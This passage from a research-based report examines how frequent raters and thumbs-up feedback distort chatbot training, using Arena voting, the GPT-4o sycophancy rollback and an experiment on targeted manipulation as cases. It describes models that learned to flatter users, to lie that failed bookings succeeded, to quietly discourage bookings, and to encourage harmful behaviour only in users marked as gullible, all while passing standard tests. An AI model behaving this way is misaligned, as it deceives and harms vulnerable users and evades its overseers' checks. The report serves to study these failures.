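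Ebert also checked for fraud by comparing each user's votes with the community's consensus and flagging anyone whose disagreement would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 cases. The test flagged 31 accounts. It can hardly ever flag people who vote only a few times. If a typical user agrees with the consensus 70% of the time, someone who opposed it every time would need ten votes to be flagged, and the median user cast eight. Meta's filter for BlenderBot tended to remove honest people who rated seldom, whereas this one can remove only people who rate a lot, including honest ones with unusual taste. Ebert finds that voters favour models with colourful surfaces, while professionals care more about the underlying mesh, so the test might flag a professional who voted accordingly for months.

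### A model can learn the rater instead of the task

Before chatbots, researchers met the same problem in datasets for testing language understanding. Dataset creators commonly hired a few good workers and had each write many examples. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined three such datasets. Models performed better when they were also given an identifier for the worker who wrote each example, and they could learn to recognise the most productive workers from the text alone. Models often did worse on examples by workers who had written none of the training data.

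Suppose one worker wrote a tenth of the questions and usually made the longest option the correct one. A model could score well by learning to recognize that worker's style and pick the longest option, regardless of the question. Tests would not reveal this if the same worker had also written a tenth of the test questions. Geva and colleagues therefore recommend using different writers for the training and test examples.

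Their workers wrote the examples, whereas someone who clicks thumbs up or down only judges an answer. But chat users and Anthropic's crowdworkers also wrote the prompts, which can reveal who wrote them, so a reward model could learn those people's habits in the same way.

Bai and colleagues ran a check that might not detect this. They split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, trained a chatbot to score highly on one, and scored the chatbot with the other. The two reward models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores. If the researchers split the data at random, the same prolific workers supplied both halves, and a chatbot that had learned those workers' habits would score well on both models. Splitting the data by worker would have been a better test of whether the chatbot pleased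 people in general.

*Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that few public datasets have several people judge the same item and keep each person's label, and that the widely used HelpSteer2 has no annotator identities. The study used MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons between six models. The two groups disagreed substantially about individual answers but ranked the six models identically. With ten models, the same amount of disagreement changed the ranking with a probability of 0.86. A reward model learns from the individual answers, so the disagreement would affect it even where the ranking stayed the same.

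To test whether prolific annotators distort averages, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) calculated its results for each category of question twice, once giving every judgement equal weight and once giving every annotator equal weight. The results differed by less than one point in each category. Here, as in the Arena votes, giving the most active people less weight or none hardly changed the averages. Neither test shows what would happen to a model trained on the reweighted data.

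### Careless votes

Some heavy voters may not be reading the answers. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, simulated such voting with 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models. They assumed the original votes were all sincere, replaced a fraction of them with random choices, and recalculated the ranks of three models.

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
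|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three models moved by five places, one up and the other down. Random votes pull every win rate towards 50%, so a model that wins 70% of its decisive contests would win 68%, but the order of the models stays roughly the same. The movements in the table are mostly due to chance, which affects these models more because they appear together in fewer than 10% of the comparisons. Deliberate votes have more effect, and when Zhao and colleagues instead gave 10% of the votes to the model they wanted to promote, each of the three rose by at least four places. A taste that frequent raters share affects the rankings more as these deliberate votes do than as random ones do, although nobody intends any harm.

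Zhao and colleagues could not estimate how many real voters are careless. *RSI Arena* (2026) gives a first indication. It ran for four days at a conference on language models and online, and included some comparisons with one off-topic answer. Voters passed 100 of 102 of these checks, and 161 of 167 in a second round. Someone pressing one of the four buttons at random would pass about a quarter of the time, so the failures suggest that about 3% of votes in the first round and 5% in the second were random. These figures may understate carelessness among the general public, because conference visitors probably pay more attention and an off-topic answer is easy to spot. The organisers also discarded 394 of the 1,685 ordinary votes in the first round after wider checks.

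Carelessness is easier to detect in frequent raters than in occasional ones because they leave a longer record. Chiang and colleagues tried to detect careless Arena users with a statistical test that compared each user's votes with past votes on the same models. They ran it on 25 users who had typed "hi" a hundred times or entered gibberish, and on 25 normal users with at least 50 votes each. At its stricter setting, the test flagged 14 users, 13 of them correctly, but missed the other 12 careless users. Arena also limits how many votes one address can cast in a day.

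Disagreement among raters is alone a poor sign of carelessness. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer-science students to rate answers to open-ended questions such as how to improve education. The students had clear criteria and unlimited time, yet their agreement ranged from slightly worse than chance to a kappa of 0.27.

### How paid, volunteer and casual raters compare

*ResponseRank* (2025) gives the number of annotators behind MultiPref as 227, which makes it possible to place a second paid dataset beside the others.

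| Collection | Raters | Number of raters | Judgements per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | Paid crowdworkers | 143 | about 1,100 |
| MultiPref | Paid crowdworkers and experts | 227 | about 180 |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | over 13,500 | about 34 |
| 3D Arena | Visitors with an account | 8,096 | 15 |
| Chatbot Arena, to January 2024 | Casual visitors | 90,051 | 2.7 |

Paying people produces a lot of data from very few of them. It also removes a bias that volunteers and casual visitors bring. Paid workers judge every answer they are shown, while a visitor can read two dull answers and leave without voting. The extremity bias seen in product reviews should therefore be weaker in paid data, though none of these collections has measured it.

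It is unclear which kind of rater judges better. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students at Berkeley fact-check answers from 160 Arena contests. Visitors' votes agreed with the students' 73% to 83% of the time, while two students agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The agreement between visitors and students is hard to compare with the 63% between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, because the Arena contests set GPT-4-Turbo against clearly weaker models, whereas Anthropic's workers often chose between two answers from the same model. On *Search Arena* (2025), a version for models that search the web, experts and visitors agreed on 68% of a sample of 100 votes, excluding ties.

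Search Arena does not treat the remaining 32% as errors, noting that only the person who typed a question knows what they hoped to get. Anthropic's crowdworkers also judged answers to their own questions, but Anthropic paid them to ask those questions.

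## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, trained partly on thumbs ratings

Unlike the raters behind a public dataset, the people whose thumbs ratings train ChatGPT are impossible for anyone outside OpenAI to count. Their ratings probably contributed to the best-documented failure of a chatbot trained on its users' reactions. On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, with an updated version. It finished on Friday and started reversing the change on Monday because the new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they seemed to want to hear.

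OpenAI said the model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that when a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the model replied that the idea had potential. Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

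### From a new reward signal to a rollback

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in isolation, including better use of user feedback, changes to ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One of the changes was the new reward signal built from thumbs ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

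Adding a new signal can do this even if the old one doesn't change. In an invented example, a plain answer scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a weight of w and the primary signal a weight of 1 − w, the plain answer totals 0.7 − 0.2w and the flattering one totals 0.6 + 0.3w. The flattering answer wins once w exceeds 0.2, even though it still scores lower on the primary signal.

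Some reward signals may also be easier to optimise than others. Lambert (2025) argues in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that reinforcement learning always optimises the simplest of its rewards and that the thumbs reward was probably too easy to over-optimise. Meta's experiment with hearts fits this argument, since hearts rose while the helpfulness score fell.

It is uncertain how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates, and the late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. The thumbs signal added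 in April cannot explain that earlier flattery.

Part of the earlier flattery may have come from side-by-side comparisons. A Wall Street Journal article, which the newspaper To Vima republished in February 2026, reports that researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on the users' choices.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before launch. Its offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI then tried a few candidate versions on live users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

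The staff who tried the model by hand were less happy, and some told the company that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI's post-mortem, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees, however, told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts agree that OpenAI then had to choose between favourable numbers and a few people's doubts, and that it launched the model because the users who tried it had liked it.

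Complaints began immediately. Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. The full rollback started on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours.

### Whose approval was it?

OpenAI's explanation is that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses, but the company does not say which users' feedback does so. At least three explanations fit what OpenAI has published, and they call for different remedies.

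The simplest explanation is that most people reward agreement. A person may click thumbs-up on one flattering answer, yet dislike a chatbot that flatters them all the time. This could happen even if all users had the same preferences. OpenAI leans toward this explanation in its first post, which attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. This is always the case with thumbs ratings, no matter which users give them.

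Ratings of Claude offer some support. Sharma and colleagues found that interactions with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up than rated interactions overall. The pattern held across topics. But the researchers counted interactions, not people, so a small group with many such conversations could have raised the figure.

Another possibility is that frequent raters reward agreement more than other people do, and so pull the average across all clicks towards flattery. Lambert writes that he has long wondered who regularly clicks the thumbs-up button. Frustration can explain a thumbs-down, but a habit of approving is harder to explain.

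Studies of heavy users make this plausible. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes, and their conversations had more emotional content. The MIT Media Lab warns that these correlations do not show that heavy use causes harm. The studies also concern heavy users, who may not be frequent raters. Evidence from Chatbot Arena weighs against this explanation, since its most active voters had opinions close to everyone else's, and voters there became slightly harsher with experience.

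A third explanation is that the users in OpenAI's test were unrepresentative. OpenAI says only that they were a small number of users. A small group is not a problem in itself if the company picks people at random, but even then a short test tends to collect an unrepresentative mix. This could explain why OpenAI released the model, but not why the model flattered users, because training finished before the test began.

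Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people in the test liked HH, while OpenAI's most vocal users hated it. People who post about ChatGPT on X or Reddit are probably heavy users, so their complaints count against the idea that heavy users as a group wanted flattery. The complaints don't show whether frequent raters wanted it, because nobody knows whether the people who complained in public ever rated a response.

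OpenAI could distinguish the explanations with data it has or could collect. It would need a pseudonym for each rater, a measure of how flattering each rated answer was, and the number of days each person had used ChatGPT before the test.

| Explanation | Ratings of flattering answers | The April test, analysed again |
|---|---|---|
| Most users reward agreement | Occasional and frequent raters approve about equally often | The update still wins when each person counts once |
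| Frequent raters reward agreement more | Approval rises with the number of ratings a person has given | The update wins on clicks but loses when each person counts once |
| The test group was unrepresentative | No particular pattern | The update loses when the results are reweighted to match all users |

More than one of these could be true at once. Even the full set of ratings would leave out people who never rate. To learn their views, OpenAI would have to show pairs of answers to a random sample of users and get most of them to choose. OpenAI could test the frequent raters' influence more directly by training the reward model twice, once on all thumbs ratings and once with a cap on ratings per user, and comparing how much the two resulting chatbots flatter users.

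Once everyone had the update, OpenAI could compare the update's ratings from the launch weekend with those from the earlier test. A sharp fall would suggest that the test group had been unusual, although mocking posts on social media might also have changed how people rated. OpenAI says it monitored user feedback that weekend but has not published the thumbs ratings.

### Why a short test collects heavy users

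*On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a flaw that A/B tests have even when the company assigns users to the old and new versions at random. People enter the test only if they use the product during the test, and frequent users are more likely to do that.

In one example, a website has 200 users. Half visit every day, and each of the others has a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test will include all 100 heavy users but only about 50 light users, so heavy users make up about two thirds of the test but only half of the population.

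In general, someone who visits on any given day with probability p has a chance of

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

of appearing in a test that lasts k days. In the example, a week is enough to bring in nearly all the light users. But many real products have people who visit far less often. Someone who comes about once a month has only a 21% chance of appearing in a one-week test and a 38% chance of appearing in a two-week one.

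Wang and colleagues worked out the size of the bias for a common type of measure, which adds up each user's results over the test and divides by the number of days. If Δ is the true effect of the change, the test will on average report

Δ / (share of all users who appear during the test).

The one-day test in the example would therefore overstate the effect by a third, because only 150 of the 200 users appear in it. The researchers show that in a population with many very light users, the bias is roughly proportional to 1/k, so doubling the length of the test only halves the bias.

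A proposed correction recalculates the result with each day left out in turn and uses the differences to estimate how much the missing users matter. In simulated 14-day tests with a true effect of 0.333, the ordinary estimate was too high by 0.022 on average, and the corrected one was too low by 0.002. When the simulated users gradually tired of the new feature, as people may well do with flattery, the ordinary estimate was too high by 0.037 and the correction removed only about two thirds of the error.

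The bias in this measure exaggerates an effect but cannot reverse it, because dividing by a positive share never changes the sign. It could not have made an update that users disliked overall look popular. A different measure can reverse the result. In that one, the company averages each person's reactions over the days they used the product, then averages across the people in the test. Wang and colleagues mention a measure of this kind but do not work through its bias.

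Suppose that half of a product's users come daily and half come about once a month. An update raises the daily users' approval by 5 points and lowers the monthly users' by 10, so approval across all users falls by 2.5 points. But in a one-week test, daily users outnumber monthly users by almost five to one, and approval appears to rise by about 2.4 points. The test would have to run for three weeks to show a fall.

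Counting thumbs gives heavy users even more weight. Daily users visit 30 times as often as light users, so if both groups are equally likely to rate on each visit, daily users will supply about 97% of the ratings however long the test lasts. A longer test can reach the missing light users, but the company has to count people instead of clicks to stop heavy users from dominating the results.

It is unclear how far this applies to OpenAI's test, because the company has not said how long the test ran, how it chose the users, or whether it averaged over ratings or people. The previous update had come out in late March, so the test probably lasted a few weeks at most. The correction Wang and colleagues propose might not have worked anyway. It assumes that the change being tested does not affect how often people visit, but employees said that HH brought people back more often.

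### What OpenAI changed

In its first post, OpenAI promised to revise how it collects and uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This could reduce the influence of frequent raters, because a person has one long-term opinion of a chatbot however many answers they rate. A measure of satisfaction after three months could therefore count each person once. It would also account for the difference between liking one flattering answer and liking the model.

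OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says that the company has changed how it uses feedback and is improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It also says that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful. But people had returned to HH more often than to its rivals, so a measure based on daily return would have favoured the flattering version too. Such a measure also mostly reflects people who are close to being daily users. Someone who needs a chatbot twice a year barely affects it, however satisfied they are. A survey of a random sample of account holders, including people who had stopped using ChatGPT, would be slower and more expensive but would not have these faults.

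OpenAI also planned to offer, in some cases, an opt-in "alpha" phase before launch for users who wanted to give direct feedback. These volunteers will be keener than the average user and probably more practised with chatbots, so treating their opinions as votes would add more self-selection to a process that already favours heavy users. They could still help find faults, because a few people can discover a real fault without being representative. Keen users noticed the flattery within hours of the April launch, although the average scores from the test had not revealed it.

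OpenAI also announced two changes that do not depend on who rates. It said that it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and that it would add evaluations for sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the model that replaced GPT-4o, reports that the company also scored responses for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real use, and used the scores as a reward signal in training. This directly counteracted any signal that rewards agreement.

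GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 on the offline sycophancy test, where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI rarely reports results separately for two kinds of user, but these figures don't show which responses either group preferred.

User preferences still have a role in GPT-5. OpenAI continuously trains the GPT-5 router, which decides which of several models should answer each request, on signals that include how often users prefer its responses and when they switch models themselves. People who switch models by hand are probably power users, so their habits may influence which model answers everyone else. The system card's section on sycophancy does not mention thumbs ratings, and the August post does not say whether OpenAI still trains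 on them.

### GPT-4o withdrawn, restored and retired

Users can also influence a company without using the rating buttons. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from most people's accounts without warning. Many users complained on Reddit, and Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within three days of the launch, Altman had announced that GPT-4o would return. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

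In an interview with Heath that month, *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said that growth looked very good. He described the people who wanted the old models as a "vocal minority of power users" and said that average users did not spend their time on Reddit. He brought GPT-4o back anyway, partly because he thought usage data might not show how power users felt. OpenAI had kept the older models on its $200-a-month plan from the start but had underestimated how many power users were on cheaper plans.

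Turley's estimate of the group's size may have been too low. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October he told staff the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users, and that an accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The August complaints may have come from a few people with unusual tastes, or from the most outspoken members of a much larger group.

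Two studies describe what the protesters wrote under the slogan "Keep4o". *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found emotional attachment to the model in 27% of them, dependence on it for work or other practical tasks in 13%, and both in about 6%. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers about 57,400 posts, of which 15% described experiences with GPT-4o and 11% concerned collective action. These are shares of posts, and if participation in the protest was as unequal as in most online communities, a small group of people wrote many of them.

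On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That could still be hundreds of thousands of people, as the Wall Street Journal article pointed out. It would be about 800,000 if the base is the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had reached by late 2025.

The 0.1% figure also understates how popular the model was among people who could use it. Only subscribers had access to GPT-4o, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. If one user in twenty paid, the figure would correspond to about 2% of paying users each day, and other subscribers may have used the model less often. People briefed on the decision told the newspaper that another reason for it was OpenAI's difficulty in containing the model's potential for harm.

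By then the group had affected other users as well as its own access. According to OpenAI, feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users" who preferred GPT-4o's warmth directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the models nearly everyone had moved to. Some of the changes were optional, such as a "Friendly" style and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI also reported improvements to the models' personality, which would reach people who never opened the settings. A per-user cap on ratings would not have limited this influence, because none of it depended on ratings.

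The same users had less success opposing the model's retirement. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, one of which demanded "the retirement of Sam Altman, not GPT-4o". OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on the announced date but kept it available to software developers, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

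## A simulated test in which 2% of users reward manipulation

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 flattered everybody, which helped people notice the problem within hours. A chatbot trained on ratings could behave badly only towards users who reward it for doing so, and well towards everyone else. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether this can happen when very few users reward manipulation. They simulated the users with language models, so the experiment shows what training on thumbs ratings can do, but doesn't show that any company's training has done it.

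### Training on thumbs without pairs

The researchers trained their chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a good-or-bad label for each answer. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues designed the method in *KTO* (2024) because companies can collect such labels faster and more cheaply than side-by-side comparisons. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

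KTO adjusts the chatbot directly, without a reward model. For each rated answer it calculates

r = log (probability that the current chatbot gives this answer to this prompt / probability that the original chatbot would have given it),

so r is positive if training has made the answer more likely. Training then tries to reduce a penalty. With the default weights, it is

1 − σ(β(r − z)) after a thumbs-up, and 1 − σ(β(z − r)) after a thumbs-down.

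σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, β sets how quickly it rises, and z is the reference point, an estimate of the chatbot's overall drift from the original. A thumbs-up pushes r up and a thumbs-down pushes it down. Because the curve flattens at both ends, a rating that clashes sharply with what the chatbot already does has little effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against mistaken labels, but acknowledge that KTO may also ignore examples that are hard to learn but important.

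A company can give thumbs-up and thumbs-down different weights if one is much rarer than the other. In a test on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, KTO still outperformed a standard method for paired data after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples. These weights don't depend on who clicked, so frequent raters count for more, as they do in a reward model fitted to pooled clicks. KTO remains in use, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, adapts it for models that write code.

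### The loop and its four settings

Williams and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the chatbot talked with users simulated by a language model, in situations that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written. The language model then rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, and left the rest unlabelled. One pass of KTO on the labelled conversations produced the chatbot for the next round. The researchers stopped when the ratings no longer rose.

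| Setting | Starting situations | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 76,800 | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling again | To encourage the wish |
| Booking assistance | 12,800 | Not hearing that a booking had failed | To say that it had succeeded, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on risky actions | 25,600 | Having enjoyed the risky action | To leave out the dangers |
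| Political questions | 12,800 | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

The original chatbot behaved well except in some of its advice on risky actions. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme.

In these runs, every user rewarded the harmful behaviour. That is reasonable for the booking setting, because only the chatbot is shown the error message and almost anyone would thank it for a booking that seemed to have gone through. It is unrealistic for therapy talk because, as the researchers point out, many people who confess to a gambling problem would rate honest advice above permission to gamble.

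### Shrinking the gullible group to 2%

The researchers split the therapy users into two groups. One group gave high ratings to validation, even of harmful plans, while the other preferred compassionate replies that set boundaries. The chatbot could tell them apart because each conversation began with notes about the user, presented as its memory of earlier sessions. Claude had written notes implying that users in the first group were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the notes on the second group implied that those users were independent.

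Williams and colleagues trained the chatbot on different mixtures of the two groups, with gullible users making up as little as 2%. They reported that the harm to gullible users showed little sign of decreasing as the group shrank. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the work, Carroll said that the chatbot treated the remaining 98% appropriately, or much as it had before training.

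One pair of replies from the 2% version shows the difference. Both are to the same message from a restaurant owner called Mateo, who writes that he shouts at his staff, snaps at his wife and wants to stop. When the notes describe him as open to feedback, the chatbot praises his courage and suggests exploring the causes of his anger. When they describe him as believing the chatbot's advice is infallible, it tells him that his staff and family are weak and that he should assert his dominance.

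### Influence on the average and on a recognisable group

The reason 2% was enough lies in the words "to this prompt" in the definition of r. Suppose first that nothing in the prompts distinguishes gullible users from others, and that a share q of the ratings of some kind of answer are thumbs-up. Writing u for β(r − z), the average penalty for that kind of answer is

q(1 − σ(u)) + (1 − q)σ(u) = q + (1 − 2q)σ(u).

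Making the answer more likely raises σ(u), which reduces the penalty only if q is above one half. If the company weights the labels so that thumbs-up and thumbs-down count equally in total, the threshold is the average approval rate instead. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a related result, that when people disagree about which of two answers to the same prompt is better, a KTO update with equal weights makes the majority's choice relatively more likely.

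In this situation a minority's influence is limited by its share of the clicks. If 2% of users like harmful validation and everyone else dislikes it, the 2% would have to click more than 49 times as often as the others to outweigh them. Participation inequality can produce gaps that large, as in the invented example where 1% of raters supplied half of the clicks, but a group with only 2% of the clicks would be outvoted.

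The calculation changes when the prompt includes notes about the user, because q then has one value for prompts with "gullible" notes and another for prompts with "independent" notes. Almost all ratings of harmful validation are favourable after "gullible" notes and unfavourable after "independent" notes, so training can satisfy both groups by making the harmful answer more likely after the first and less likely after the second. Because one model serves both groups, the majority's ratings could still affect how it answers the minority, but in the experiment they did not prevent the harm. The minority must supply enough ratings for the chatbot to learn the pattern, and in a large product a very small share of users can do so.

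ChatGPT users rate an estimated 600 million answers a year. If 1% of those answers concerned personal problems, and gullible users rated 2% of that 1%, they would give 120,000 such ratings a year, more than the 76,800 starting situations in the therapy setting.

Being able to recognise a minority of users also protects everyone else from their taste. If the chatbot could have identified the 100 frequent raters in the invented example from their prompts, it could have learned to flatter them and answer the other 9,900 plainly. A company comparing averages would then have seen every group getting what it rated highly. But a small number of ratings can still affect people outside the group that gave them. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that a few hundred ratings by one user changed what a model told others.

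Paid annotators are usually harder to target in this way, because the model has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can exploit only weaknesses that most annotators share, such as not checking facts. Williams and colleagues name one exception, annotators who judge replies in their own conversations, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did.

### Standard tests did not find the problem

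The researchers ran their trained chatbots through three public tests. One measures how far a user's stated opinion changes the chatbot's answers to quiz questions. Another measures whether its comments on a poem, argument or solution change with the user's attitude to the work. The third measures how often at least one of 25 completions of a sentence is toxic. The version of the study presented at a conference the following year gives the scores. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) report the following, where lower is better:

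| Chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in comments | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gullible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gullible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with safety data mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The chatbot trained on the 2% mixture scored about the same as the original. The test questions don't include notes about a gullible user, so they never trigger the manipulative behaviour. The chatbot that learned to lie about bookings had exactly the same three scores as before training, and the one that learned to play down risks scored better than the original on all three.

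Inspecting real conversations would work better than testing with fixed questions, at least when the harm is blatant. A random sample of 100 therapy conversations from the 2% mixture would have an 87% chance of including at least one gullible user. A language model acting as judge recognised most of the harmful replies in therapy talk and political questions, but it often missed the subtler steering in the other two settings. Only the company, not outside testers, can search the conversations its chatbot was trained on.

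The researchers had the chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, but this helped little, as the chatbot mostly justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They caution that this reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

### The attempted remedies

In one attempt, the researchers mixed safety examples from Anthropic's crowdworker data and a similar public dataset into every round of training. Harmful behaviour in therapy conversations remained common even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. The test scores improved, as the last row of the table shows, so a developer relying on them would have concluded that the chatbot was safer than before any of this training. The safety examples concern other people's prompts and do not remove the gullible users' ratings from the training data.

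The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge the conversations selected for training and remove harmful ones. The researchers tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off, and a version that turned the removed conversations into thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best.

The filter failed in two ways. In therapy talk and political questions, it removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead. When a ticket request for a film festival failed, it suggested that reading subtitles through several films might be tiring and that the user could try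 a shorter film first. A user would eventually discover an invented booking, but might never suspect that this advice was hiding an error.

Neither remedy changed whose ratings counted. A per-user cap would have made no difference, because each simulated user had a different starting situation and nobody rated more often than anyone else. An audience member at Carroll's talk asked whether a model could identify gullible users and keep their ratings out of training. Carroll thought the chatbot might already contain the information needed to do so, but had no firm answer. Such a filter would also remove those users' honest complaints.

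### How far the result carries over to real products

The experiment cannot show how many real people would reward validation, because the researchers instructed the rating model to do so when playing a gullible user. The high share of thumbs-up that Sharma and colleagues found on potentially distorting conversations with Claude is indirect evidence that some do. Williams and colleagues also point to a study from the same period in which models trained on human judgements learned to mislead the people judging them. They add that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. There are only a handful of these cases, and such platforms may attract more vulnerable people to begin with.

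In the experiment, the gullible users' conversations could be labeled in every round, whereas real users leave most answers unrated. If vulnerable people seldom rate answers, a chatbot gets little feedback from which to learn how to please them.

Recognising the gullible users was easy in the main experiment, because the notes nearly spelled out who they were. The researchers tested weaker cues in further runs, with gullible users making up half of the population:

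- With no notes and only subtle differences in the messages, the chatbot struggled to separate the groups after one message but had no trouble after two.
- With identical opening messages, it had to rely on how the conversation developed. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gullible users and 20% of those with the others.
- With notes that differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for gullible users and blue for the rest, it learned the harmful behaviour faster than with the original notes.

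The colour result matters most for ordinary products because it shows that a cue need not be related to vulnerability. Any trait that happens to go with high ratings of bad answers could work. The identical messages, however, suggest a limit that isn't apparent when half the users are gullible. If only 2% of users were gullible and the chatbot recognised them no better than those percentages imply, about 93% of the people it treated as gullible would not be, and they would rate the harmful reply badly. If a wrong guess loses as much approval as a right one gains, the behaviour raises total approval only when a cue is more than 49 times as common among gullible users as among the rest, and the 2% result depends on a cue that strong.

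Williams and colleagues expected these ratios to change with the share of gullible users. The 2024 version of their paper states that training "will learn" to target a group as small as 2%, while the 2025 version says more cautiously that it "can". The later version also adds that the incentive depends partly on how easy the group is to identify. Chatbots that remember earlier conversations probably have better cues for identifying these users than those that don't.

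Llama-3-8B-Instruct is small by current standards. The researchers repeated the training on Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour also increased in those models. They did not use these larger models to test how small the minority could be. Larger models may detect weaker cues, but their developers have more ways to counteract what they learn.

The basic experiment may differ most from a commercial chatbot in using thumbs ratings as its only measure of quality. Meta and OpenAI have both combined user reactions with other reward signals. A safety score applied to the same reply that a gullible user likes would directly oppose that user's rating, which the mixed-in safety examples did not do. The scoring system would still have to recognise the harm, and a judge told to look for hidden errors failed to flag the booking chatbot's advice about subtitles.

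## Correcting for who rates: a 2026 method, caps on each user and their limits

The filters that Williams and colleagues tried remove ratings based on what those ratings reward. A company can also correct for who gave the ratings, as pollsters do when they have interviewed too many pensioners and give each pensioner's answer less weight. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), both at Cisco, applied this idea to estimate what share of a chatbot's answers people find satisfactory, using conversation topics in place of age groups.

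### Reweighting by topic

Software first sorts the prompts into topics by similarity of meaning. For each topic t, the company counts the answers (nₜ), the ratings (mₜ) and the thumbs-up (yₜ). If the chatbot gave N answers in all, the corrected approval rate is

Σ (nₜ / N) × qₜ,

where qₜ is the estimated approval rate for the topic. In the simplest version, qₜ is roughly yₜ / mₜ, the share of the topic's ratings that are positive, although the statistical model pulls topics with few ratings towards the overall average.

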